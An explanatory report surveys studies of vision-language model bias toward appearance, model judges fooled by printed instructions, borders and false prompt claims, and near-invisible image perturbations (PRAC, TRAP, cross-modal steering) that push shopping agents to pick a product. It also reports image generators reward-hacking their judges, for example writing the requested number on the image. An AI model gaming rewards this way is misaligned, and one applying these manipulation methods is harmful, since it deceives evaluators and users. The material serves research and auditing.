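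Fifteen of the 34 edited attributes produced nearly 80% of the total shift, compared with the 44% expected if all 34 had mattered equally. The effect is therefore concentrated, but not in just a handful of attributes. The exact share depends on which attributes the researchers included. The result suggests that auditors start with a short list that includes unflattering changes, since worn clothing had 1.4 times the effect of formal clothing and messy hair had 5.5 times the effect of slicked-back hair.

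Mostly the same features influenced all six models, but the size of the effect varied. Gemma 4's judgments shifted 42% less than Gemma 3's on questions about wealth and appearance, even though the Gemma 4 version tested was smaller. Gemma 4, the newest of the six, still responded to the same kinds of cue.

### Beauty filters

Attractiveness is harder to isolate than clothing because it depends on many features at once. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà et al., 2025) compared photographs of 462 real people with versions altered by a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Everyone wore identical clothing and a neutral expression against a plain background. Human raters had found 96% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive.

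Seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters answered 91 two-option questions about each picture, covering jobs, character traits and social conditions such as wealth. Averaged across models, the filter made a statistically significant difference on 83.8% of all the questions and on 92.6% of the 33 that offered a positive and a negative trait. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures of 86.2% and 94.8%. On those 33 questions, the filter nearly always pushed the answers toward the positive trait. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises judgments of unrelated ones.

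These percentages are the share of questions on which the filter had a detectable effect, not the share of decisions it changed. With 462 people and 12 answers per question for each picture, even a small average shift can be statistically significant, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an individual would receive a different answer.

The filter had a stronger effect on judgments of women than of men in all seven models. In five of them, it also widened the differences between judgments of men and women. The effect was weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups, and for older people than for middle-aged ones. In three models, the filter narrowed the differences between judgments of racial groups. Gulati and colleagues suggest that it makes faces of different races look more alike.

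They also note that beauty filters make people look younger. Since models judge older faces less favourably, some of the apparent effect of attractiveness may be an effect of age. Separating the two effects would require a filter that leaves apparent age unchanged.

### Photographs attached to a résumé

Neither of these studies gave the models any information about a person's qualifications, but *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) added pictures to fictional résumés for three jobs at a technology start-up. The résumés were deliberately weak or middling so that other information could affect the ratings. Each applicant's score was the sum of a model's ratings on ten questions about competence.

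They generated 3,000 social-media pictures in 25 settings, using software that keeps a person's face the same across settings. In other trials, they added one of 200 written descriptions of hobbies instead of a picture. The table shows how three of the settings changed the total score compared with the résumé alone.

| Model | Office | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
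| GPT-4o-mini | +2.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.3 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

When any picture was attached, LLaVA-OneVision raised the score by about four points and InternVL lowered it slightly, and the picture's setting mattered much less. GPT-4o responded mainly to the setting, so an applicant could gain about two points by using a picture set in an office instead of a kitchen. That averages 0.2 points per question over ten questions, which would rarely rescue a hopeless application but could decide between two similar ones.

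The paper's main conclusion is that pictures influence models more than text does. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini allow the fairest comparison because they received both. Office and studio pictures clearly changed GPT-4o's scores more than any text did. But the texts described only hobbies, and pictures of hobbies changed its scores no more (−0.2 to +0.7) than the texts did (−0.3 to +1.0). For this model, the professional setting seems to matter more than the medium. GPT-4o-mini responded more to pictures even when both concerned hobbies. There were also exceptions among the text-only models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, took 4.7 points off an applicant who baked.

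Kim, Ryu and colleagues count a change in score as a halo effect only if the model's reliance on things outside the résumé, as measured from its written reasons, accounts for the whole change. By this definition, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no halo effect from pictures, although some pictures raised its scores by more than two points. A model without a halo effect in this study may therefore still respond to an irrelevant picture.

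Short silent videos of a man in an office, a café or a house had similar effects. GPT-4o-mini raised the score by 2.0 to 2.5 points, so the background accounted for only about half a point of that. All the clips showed a white man, so the video test doesn't measure the effect for other applicants.

Photographs can also show a model a person's race or gender, which it would otherwise have to infer from the résumé. *PopResume* (2026) compares résumés with and without generated profile photographs. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding photographs noticeably increased the direct effect of demographic traits on the score, meaning the part not explained by differences in qualifications.

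Chen and colleagues gave models an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and asked them to recommend a salary. Changing only the face changed the salaries that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended. The size and direction of the racial gaps depended on the occupation, so a company that audited its model on one job could miss a bias in another. The gaps were largest for chief executives.

There is less evidence on the leading models of 2026. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) tests 27 models on rating people's personalities from video. Its "prejudice rate" measures how often a model gives a correct rating but can't connect it to the right visual cues. The rate was 70% for GPT-4o, 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models seem better at basing a rating on what the person does in the video, but the test doesn't measure whether a different face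 or outfit would change the models' ratings.

### What an applicant can change

An applicant can easily change the clothes, background or lighting in a photograph, and with an image editor they don't need a real suit or office. None of these experiments varies lighting separately. If such features improve a model's judgment of an applicant, applicants have a reason to manipulate them. Those who know about the bias gain an advantage, which shrinks as more people exploit it, as with the orange product cards.

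Highly attractive AI-generated faces may put other applicants at a disadvantage. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults evaluate candidates for a customer-service job. Participants who had seen such faces rated real candidates lower and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect. The evaluators were human, so it is unclear whether a model that compares many applicants at once would react the same way.

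Applicants can't change their age, race or facial structure, and penalising them for these traits is discrimination. Body type should be treated the same way, since nobody should have to lose weight to avoid a penalty. If older applicants can offset an age penalty by wearing a suit, the model still treats them worse, because they have to do something extra to be scored the same as younger applicants.

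Many features fall between fixed traits and chosen presentation. An applicant can remove a headscarf but should not have to. Acne is temporary for many people but seldom a choice, and in StylisticBias it lowered the share of favourable answers for young faces by 6.5 percentage points. Hair length is a choice, but long hair made judgments slightly less favourable for men and slightly more favourable for women. Using a beauty filter is also a choice, but the filter imitates facial features that other people have naturally. An audit that treats every editable feature as harmless "presentation" would miss discrimination based on these features.

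### How close the experiments are to real hiring

StylisticBias and *Beauty and the Bias* are far from real hiring. They force a model to choose between descriptions such as "honest" and "fraudulent" based on a face, when a sensible person would decline to answer. *FairLens* (2026), a set of questions about people in hiring, legal and healthcare settings, includes "cannot tell" as an option. Models do sometimes refuse to choose, which was the main reason Chen and colleagues discarded 19% of their forced comparisons. The résumé experiments are closer to real hiring, but they use invented applicants and don't track whether a decision leads to an interview or a job offer.

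The best-documented commercial case is HireVue, which sells video interviews to employers and used to score applicants' facial expressions. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company stopped in March 2020, after internal research found that visual analysis no longer added much to the analysis of language. By then EPIC, a US privacy group, had filed a complaint about the practice. According to SHRM, HireVue's platform had hosted over 19 million interviews for more than 700 customers, though that total may include interviews without facial scoring.

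HireVue now says its AI scores only the transcript, and its *Our Science* page excludes facial expressions, appearance, background and tone of voice. If that is accurate, a better shirt or a tidier room can't raise an applicant's automated score, though it may still impress a recruiter who watches the video. Relying on speech has its own risks. An outside audit recommended that the company investigate possible bias against some accents, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

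It is unclear whether any employer now deliberately uses a vision-language model to score photographs or video of applicants. This could also happen by accident, because a model given scanned résumés as images receives any photograph on the page, even if the employer only wanted it to read the text.

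## Errors of models that score images

Developers also use vision-language models to score images made by other AI systems. Testing an image generator can take thousands of ratings, and human raters are slow and expensive. A model judge can score one image against the instruction that produced it, or pick the better of two images. It can also answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains two balloons, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

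These scores are used to rank competing systems and as rewards in training. A generator makes several images for the same request, the judge scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the high-scoring ones. If the judge has a bias, the generator can learn to exploit it without anyone intending this.

### Eight ways to alter an image

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether simple image edits raise a judge model's score. They built a set of 500 images called FRAME, with 100 each of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each image from a list of details, such as three flamingos drinking in a meadow. To vary how well the images matched their instructions, the researchers changed some details before generating the picture, so it might show four flamingos in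 a rainforest. People then rated how well each picture matched the original instruction on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.57.

Eight models judged the images, scoring them from 0 to 5 before and after each edit. Four were OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, and the others were three LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Most edits have 40 results, one for each combination of the eight judges and five image subjects, and each result is an average over 100 images. Keywords and boxes have fewer results because the researchers didn't use them on outdoor scenes, and the beauty filter has fewer because they used it only on people.

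| Edit | Results in which the score rose | Range of changes in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction printed on the image | 40 of 40 | +3.0% to +109.6% |
| One keyword from the instruction printed | 30 of 32 | −1.2% to +29.9% |
| Brightness | 35 of 40 | −2.2% to +15.8% |
| Gamma (lightness of the midtones) | 34 of 40 | −0.9% to +15.4% |
| Black border | 33 of 40 | −6.1% to +20.9% |
| Boxes drawn around objects | 21 of 32 | −8.0% to +80.2% |
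| The words "Reference Image" printed | 21 of 40 | −7.6% to +36.6% |
| Beauty filter | 4 of 8 | −8.3% to +3.8% |

The percentages are relative to each judge's usual score, so the same increase in points gives a larger percentage for a judge that usually gives low scores. Printing the instruction on animal pictures raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average score by 109.6%, from 0.83 to 1.74. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average by only 43.9%, from 3.17 to 4.56, but this was a larger increase on the same scale.

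The figures for brightness and other mild edits are probably too high, because Hwang and colleagues tried several settings of each edit and reported the most effective one for each judge and subject. For brightness they tried 16 settings, some of which darkened the image. Even if brightness made no difference, the best of 16 settings would usually show a small rise by chance. An attacker who could query the judge might search in the same way, but would need the chosen setting to work on new images, which the study did not test.

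### Why printed instructions work

This search for the best setting can't explain the effect of printed instructions, because the researchers tried the instruction and "Reference Image" in the same five positions, and "Reference Image" raised scores only about half the time.

A better explanation may be that the judge scores how well an image matches an instruction, and text that repeats the instruction matches it perfectly, whatever else the picture shows. A keyword, which repeats part of the instruction, worked almost as often but had smaller effects, while "Reference Image" repeats none of it. The evidence would be stronger if the study had also printed an unrelated sentence of the same length. Printed numbers can shift scores too, as in the street-scene experiment, but there the number suggested a particular score.

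Combining two edits usually added little. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Hwang and colleagues tried every pair and reported the best one for each subject. For indoor scenes, which had the largest gain, a black border alone raised scores by 17.1%, the printed instruction alone by 10.9%, and both together by 22.9%, less than the sum of the two. For animals, the best pair raised scores by 14.2%, compared with 14.0% for the best single edit. The printed instruction was part of the best pair for four of the five subjects.

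Larger models did not reliably resist the edits better.

| Judge | Instruction printed | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0% to +7.0% | −1.5% to +18.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +3.0% to +10.9% | −8.0% to +6.6% |
| GPT-4o | +7.5% to +44.1% | +5.7% to +80.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +9.6% to +13.8% | +0.8% to +41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.8% to +12.6% | −6.9% to +5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% to +109.6% | −5.8% to +28.4% |
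| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | +4.2% to +37.1% | +2.9% to +5.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +4.8% to +43.9% | −5.2% to −0.4% |

In the same paper, edits raised GPT-4o's scores in 67.65% of cases and GPT-4o-mini's in 64.71%. The difference is one case out of 34, which is very weak evidence about the effect of model size. The results for boxes are better evidence, because boxes affected both full-sized OpenAI models more than their "mini" versions. A model that is better at finding objects may also respond more to a mark that points them out, but the study did not test this. Prompts that warned the judge about superficial changes or asked it to reason first did not remove the biases.

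### Checking whether a new score is deserved

A higher score is an error only if the image has not improved, and Hwang and colleagues did not check this. They asked the judges to consider quality as well as relevance to the instruction, and a brighter picture might look better. In some cases the higher score may have been more accurate. GPT-4o gave the animal pictures an average of 0.67, while people gave them 2.52 on a scale that started at 1. Drawing boxes raised GPT-4o's average to 1.19, which is closer to the human ratings.

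*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, an October 2026 audit by Huang, Song and Chen, examined models that judge image edits. These models receive a photograph, an instruction such as "remove the car", and the edited result. They rate the edit from 1 to 10 on following the instruction, on editing quality, and on preserving everything else. The researchers added 13 irrelevant cues to 1,196 edits. Ten of the cues change the image, for example by adding a black border or a small sticker, and the other three change the prompt or the order of the images.

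The researchers had three models compare each type of altered image with the version before the cue was added and report whether the edit itself had changed. To test these checkers, they also used images that had only been re-saved, for which the correct answer was "no change", and images in which they had deliberately spoiled the edit. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 88 of the 93 edits that the researchers had completely undone and passed 99.6% of the re-saved images. GPT-4o-mini detected only 3 of the 93, although it detected most blurred edits, so its approval is weak evidence that an edit still follows the instruction.

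People then judged whether each image cue changed how well the editing task had been done, looking at 30 examples per cue. For half of the cues, the researchers mixed in re-saved images and hid which cue was which. Only a magnified inset in the corner of the image seemed to affect the edit. People reported at least a slight change in 11 of the 30 images with insets and in none of the re-saved images, so the researchers left insets out of their totals.

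These checks cover only whether the requested edit is still intact, not overall quality, a limit that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can fairly deduct points for a sticker in the sky when rating how well the rest of the photograph was preserved. A lower rating for following the instruction is harder to defend, because the sticker doesn't bring back a car that the edit removed.

A judge's ratings can vary even when nothing relevant has changed. Re-saving an image with no visible effect moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's rating for following the instruction by about 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.27 for Kimi K2.5. A half-point shift on a single image is therefore weak evidence of bias in Gemini, though a consistent shift across hundreds of images can still reveal one.

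The table shows the average shifts across the five judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, an older scoring method running on GPT-4o.

| Cue | Following the instruction | Quality of the editing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt claims that earlier reviewers rated the edit highly | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.41 to +0.62 |
| Caption repeating the instruction | 0.00 to +0.39 | −0.24 to +0.11 |
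| Image 20% brighter | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.25 to −0.17 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −0.45 to +0.02 |
| Red box around the edited area | −0.39 to +0.03 | −1.17 to −0.25 |
| One word from the instruction | −0.67 to −0.17 | −1.07 to −0.55 |
| Small unrelated sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.82 |

A false claim in the prompt, which is not a visual cue, was the only cue in the table that raised both ratings for every judge. A printed word lowered both ratings, the opposite of its usual effect in FRAME. One likely reason is that an edit judge also sees the original photograph, so new text looks like an unwanted change. Most of these judges are also newer than FRAME's, and the audit used one fixed setting per cue instead of searching for the most effective one. The results can't show which difference matters most.

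The caption is the closest match to FRAME's printed instruction. It raised the instruction-following rating most with the judge that runs on GPT-4o, by 0.39 points, and GPT-4o was also susceptible in FRAME. Repeating the instruction may therefore still raise ratings from some judges, even when they penalise other kinds of text.

### How shifted scores change rankings

A small shift in scores can reorder systems that are close together. Suppose system A's images deserve an average of 2.0 out of 5 and system B's deserve 2.2. If A prints the instruction on every image and this raises its scores by 15%, its average becomes 2.0 × 1.15 = 2.3, and A overtakes B. Altering just over two-thirds of its images would be enough to overtake B. If B did the same to all of its images, its average would rise to 2.53 and the correct order would return.

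Hwang and colleagues produced a reversal of this kind in direct comparisons. They generated a second set of images from the same instructions and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the two sets, in both orders. In four of the five subjects, the first set won no more often than the second. After they printed the instructions on the first set, it won more often in all four.

Huang and colleagues added cues to one image editor's results at a time and recalculated two leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 17 editors, a printed word moved that editor by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 places and changed the winner under all five judges. On the leaderboard with eight editors, none of the four cues tested changed the winner. Rankings are probably easier to change when the leading systems have similar scores.

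The order of the images can affect a model's verdict more than anything added to them. Swapping two candidate images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, compared with 10.5% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. A developer can keep only the verdicts that agree in both orders, but for this model that would leave less than a third of the comparisons.

### Scoring an answer without using the image

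Judges can also go wrong by using the image too little. The best evidence comes from a related task, in which the judge scores written answers to questions about a picture. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on this task with 1,804 examples and nine kinds of change to the input. Some changes remove information that the judge needs, for example by replacing the picture with a black rectangle. If the judge first gives a score $y$ from 1 to 10 and then gives $\hat{y}$ after the change, its sensitivity is the average of

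$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

A value of 1 means the score always falls to the minimum, and 0 means it never falls. The average was 0.98 when the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one, 0.52 when they did the same with the picture, and 0.29 when the picture was black. GPT-5.1 scored 0.19 with a black picture. At that rate, an answer that first received 9 would still receive about 7.5, even though the judge could no longer check it. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, at 0.91, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with reasoning on.

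One objection is that the judges had to give a number even when they had nothing to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore let three of the judges decline to answer. These three declined in 7% to 26% of cases, and their overall results on the remaining cases changed little.

The benchmark also includes changes that should make no difference, such as mild visual alterations or words from the question printed on the picture. On a stability measure where 1 means no change, the averages were 0.84 for visual alterations and 0.87 for printed text. Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from the judges' ordinary variation between runs, so these figures overstate the effect of the changes. Larger models were again not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family. LLaVA-Critic-7B had a slightly better overall score than the 72-billion-parameter version, which was more stable under harmless changes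 but worse at noticing missing information.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with human ones. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The likely reason is that it mostly chose the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, facts or context. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name over one that correctly said the name wasn't visible.

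When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. The first case makes up about 68% of the benchmark, which hides the problem:

$$0.68 \times 85.3\% + 0.32 \times 26.3\% \approx 66\%$$

If the two cases were equally common, accuracy would be about 56%, not much better than guessing.

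Part of this gap may be reasonable, because a judge that can't identify the correct answer should favor the more informative one if people usually prefer it. Length explains only some of the rest. When Zou and colleagues compared answers of similar length, the gap for GPT-4o shrank from 59 to 45 points.

The judges also seem able to use the picture to find errors that they often miss when they simply choose an answer. GPT-4o's accuracy in the difficult cases rose from 26.3% to 45.3% when it first corrected both answers against the picture and then compared them with the corrected version.

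### From a biased judge to a trained model

An image generator trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without an attacker. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an early case, in which the vision-language model LLaVA rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals. The generator learned to write the number on the picture instead. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". This text resembles the printed instruction in FRAME, except that the generator learned to add it during training.

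*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of training the same generator with different rewards. A reward based on human taste led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. A reward from an object detector, which favours images whose requested objects are easy to find, led to simple scenes centred on those objects. Combining the two rewards reduced these problems but did not remove them.

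Training with any of the rewards also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To find out why, the researchers used eight existing reward models to score 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a flaw. The reward models favoured the image without the flaw between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Training does little to prevent a flaw such as an extra arm if the flaw doesn't lower the reward.

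More human data does not fully solve the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained on about five million human votes between images. When the judge's score was the only reward used to train the generator FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

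They then added rewards for including what the user asked for and, where the request was strict, for leaving out everything else. They still found two recurring faults in 205 failures of the improved generator. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as scribbles on a napkin, and drifted toward photorealism even when the user wanted a storybook illustration.

Ban and colleagues built detectors for both faults and used them as a veto. If $z$ is the reward for human preference, measured relative to the average image, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

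$$\bar{z} = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

Under the veto, an image that the detectors flag as faulty loses any positive preference reward, but an image that passes gains nothing extra. A bonus for passing would give the generator another score to exploit. The trained model beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons with the veto and 52.6% with such a bonus. A Gemini model judged these comparisons, so its judgments could share some of the weaknesses that the training was meant to avoid.

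Human votes on the public Arena leaderboard are a more independent test. The final model, which averages the weights of a version trained with the detectors and one trained without them, scored 69 points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of votes between the two. The version trained without the detectors scored 57 points above the original, and the difference between it and the final model is within the margin of error. The votes therefore show that the combined rewards improved the generator, but not how much the detectors contributed.

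## Near-invisible image changes that steer an agent's choice

Printing an instruction on an image can raise the score a judge gives it, but anyone who looks at the image will notice the text. A seller who wants to avoid suspicion can instead compute a near-invisible perturbation to a product photo, which may make an agent much more likely to buy the product.

A perturbation looks like faint noise at most and means nothing to a person, whereas people can see attractive editing and often like it. *Who Pays the Price?* added false bestseller badges to a drink's package photo, but even those make a claim that a shopper can read and doubt. Because a perturbation's pattern is calculated using a particular model, it may have no effect on a different one.

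### Raising the chance of selection within a pixel limit

A digital photograph stores a red, a green and a blue level for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. If $x$ is the original photograph and $\delta$ the change, the seller's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,r}\big[P(\text{agent chooses the item}\mid x+\delta,\,p,\,r)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

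Here $p$ is the item's position on the page and $r$ is the set of rival products. The seller usually controls neither, so the goal is a high average over both. The limit $\varepsilon$ is often 8, so a pixel value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 levels. If raising level $i$ by one step changes the model's score for the item by $g_i$, the whole perturbation changes the score by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Moving every level by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Each term may be tiny, but they all add to the score, whereas the terms from random noise mostly cancel.

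Anyone with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal weights, can calculate the $g_i$ directly. A seller with black-box access, who sees only the model's answers, can either query the model many times and keep the changes that help, or compute the perturbation on an open surrogate model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call the second approach transfer.

### What the seller must know and control

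Four studies measure how such methods affect an agent's choices. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) alter a listing's photograph and text together, a method they call Cross-Modal Preference Steering. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) introduces PRAC, which draws a model's attention to one product image. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) uses an image generator to redraw the seller's picture. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) try to make an agent buy an expensive item when the user asked for the cheapest.

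| Method | Access to models | What the seller changes | What else the seller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Modal Preference Steering | The agent's answers, plus open surrogates | Photograph and description | What users ask for |
| PRAC | Weights of the agent's model or a close relative | Photograph | The general page layout |
| TRAP | Many answers from the agent's model | Photograph, with no pixel limit | The rivals' images |
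| *Penny Wise* | Weights of the agent's model or of surrogates | Photograph | Where the item will appear on the screen |

A seller can often get white-box access, because many agents run on models whose weights anyone can download. The bigger problem may be that shoppers use different agents, and the seller doesn't know which ones.

TRAP doesn't strictly belong in this group, because it limits how different the new image looks overall, not how much each pixel can change. Kang and colleagues describe its edits as imperceptible, but Seip and Hein found that its product pictures looked noticeably different from the originals and often unnatural.

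### Altering the photograph and the text together

Jiang and colleagues tested agents on pages with eight films or eight shop products, all of which fitted the user's request. The researchers picked the target at random, so an agent would choose it 12.5% of the time by chance.

For the text, GPT-4.1 repeatedly made small edits to the item's description, using the agent's choices as feedback. For the image, the researchers used a large set of open CLIP-type encoders. Because these encoders can compare images with text, a perturbation can move a photograph toward the meaning of a phrase. It maximises

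$$d\big(E(x+\delta),\,e_{\text{unfavourable}}\big)-d\big(E(x+\delta),\,e_{\text{favourable}}\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $d$ is distance, and the two $e$ terms are the encodings of an unfavourable and a favourable phrase.

The table shows how often each agent chose the target over 100 rounds.

| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and image | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and image |
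|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the increase came from the text. Averaged over all eight combinations, new text alone raised the selection rate from 12.5% to about 44%, and adding the perturbation raised it to about 48%. With 100 rounds, a four-point difference for a single model could easily be chance, although adding the perturbation never lowered the rate. An older method that fills the description with praise reached 70% with GPT-4.1 in the shop, almost as much as the combined method, but it is far easier to detect.

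The Qwen results are also not a clean test of black-box access, because the researchers used the internal scores of a Qwen2.5-VL model to decide which phrases to target. This may be one reason the image helped most with Qwen.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues changed only the photograph. They chose popular search terms, such as a brand or a material, and computed perturbations that moved a product's picture toward the term. GPT-4.1's selection rate for the altered item rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. The percentages would fit 170 trials per model. If so, GPT-4.1's increase from 20 choices to 32 could still be chance, but Qwen2.5-VL's increase is too large to be chance.

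These gains may come more from misperception than from preference. If a user asks for a marble table and the perturbation makes a table look more like marble to the model, choosing that table can be reasonable given the false evidence. But it seems easier to change what a model reports seeing than which product it chooses. In the same paper, perturbations within the same pixel limit made GPT-4o mistake one object for another, such as an apple for an orange, in 65.8% of cases.

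### Drawing attention to one product

Seip and Hein aimed at something inside the model instead of its answer. The coordinates of an agent's click depend on where the product appears, so a seller who doesn't control the position has no fixed answer to aim for. PRAC therefore tries to increase the share of the model's visual attention that goes to the seller's photograph, wherever it is on the page. It maximises the average of

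$$\log\frac{a_{t,h}(\text{product image})}{a_{t,h}(\text{whole screenshot})}$$

over the words $t$ of a reply that chooses the product and over the model's attention heads $h$, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. Each $a_{t,h}$ is the total attention that word $t$ gives to that part of the screen in head $h$. The calculation also averages over all positions on the page and varies the rival products.

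The researchers built a mock clothing shop that shows five products in a row, and altered 40 product photographs. Each appeared on 25 pages, five times in each position, alongside competing products that were not used to compute the perturbation. Agents running on four open models chose the altered product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photograph. They chose the product 35.5% of the time when its photograph carried a visible written command to choose it, and 61.1% of the time when the perturbation was aimed directly at the text of the agent's reply.

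Seip and Hein repeated the test on a mock accommodation site with eight listings. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of instruction about how the agent should reply.

| Model | Shop, unaltered | Shop, PRAC | Accommodation, unaltered | Accommodation, PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.5–20.8% | 80.8–94.4% | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.9–23.3% | 78.1–82.5% | 9.8% | 25.5% |
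| Kimi-VL | 17.3–20.2% | 96.5–98.9% | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 19.9–21.6% | 64.4–75.4% | 12.4% | 33.0% |

The shop pages left out prices so that every product was an equally valid choice. The accommodation listings included prices, ratings and room types, and the effect was much smaller there for three of the four models. Qwen3-VL was about as easy to steer on both sites. The listed details may have weakened the altered photograph's influence, but the photograph also took up less of the screen and appeared among more options, so the comparison doesn't show how much the details mattered.

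PRAC raised the altered photograph's average share of visual attention from 6.4% to 21.2%. Even with unaltered photographs, models tended to choose the products that received the most attention. When Seip and Hein ranked the five products by attention, the chosen one had an average rank between 1.43 and 2.19, depending on the model. They give 2.5 as the value for no relationship, but the average of the ranks one to five is 3, so the relationship is somewhat stronger than they state. These results still don't prove that attention causes the choice, because a perturbation also changes the visual tokens.

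### Transfer to related models

A seller can compute PRAC on a downloaded model and use it against agents built from that model. Seip and Hein tested this on four versions that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further). For three of them, the selection rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original model's. For the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to 57.8% or 35.0%, depending on the type of instruction, which was still above the rate of about 20% for the unaltered image. Fine-tuning therefore sometimes removes much of the weakness, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

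A single image perturbation computed on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together worked on all three, though selection rates were 5 to 24 points lower than with a separate perturbation for each model. This helps a seller who doesn't know which agent will visit, provided that the agent runs on one of these models or a closely related one.

The same photographs had almost no effect on two small closed models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered product about 25% of the time, compared with 21% to 24% for the unaltered one. GPT-5.4-nano chose the altered product slightly less often than the unaltered one. Their small size probably doesn't explain the failure, because with white-box access PRAC worked at least as well on the 2B and 4B Qwen3-VL models as on the 8B model. It still reached 71.5% to 80.3% on the 32B model.

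### Why TRAP failed in the retest

Seip and Hein also tested two earlier black-box methods in their shop, and neither made agents choose the target more often than an unaltered photograph did. Agents chose the target 17.6% of the time with TRAP and 19.7% of the time with AgentAttack, which alters a photograph so that CLIP-type encoders place it closer to words of praise. Yet Kang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for TRAP on three open models.

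Kang and colleagues showed four images at a time and counted an attack as a success if the model chose the altered one in more than 25% of trials, so the 100% success rate could include images chosen only 26 times out of 100. They also report that success stayed high when they raised this threshold, so many images were probably chosen much more often. This unusual measure exaggerates TRAP's strength but can't explain the whole gap, because if every TRAP image had beaten chance in the retest, the average would have been above 20%.

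The starting images probably matter more. Kang and colleagues began with deliberately bad pictures, only 14% to 21% of which passed the threshold before the attack. TRAP then redrew them with an image generator guided by a favourable description. Some of the improvement may come from repairing the bad pictures, and the main comparison doesn't include the original, unspoiled photographs. In the retest, TRAP started from ordinary product photographs, which had fewer flaws to repair and were easier to make worse.

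The original choice was also simpler than the one in the retest. The model saw four pictures side by side and answered with a letter, and the seller could tune the image against those particular rivals. According to Seip and Hein, an image generator had made the rivals from the same description as the target. In the retest, the rivals were real products that the seller had not seen, and the agent had to navigate to a full web page and choose from it.

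However, the retest used different models from the original test and a tenfold larger step size in one part of the calculation. It also kept improving each image until the image was chosen 20 points more often than chance in a four-way test, which should have helped TRAP. The most likely explanation is that TRAP can make a poor picture competitive in a small line-up but not on a realistic page. Repeating the original test with unspoiled photographs and reporting how often the model chose each image would settle much of the disagreement.

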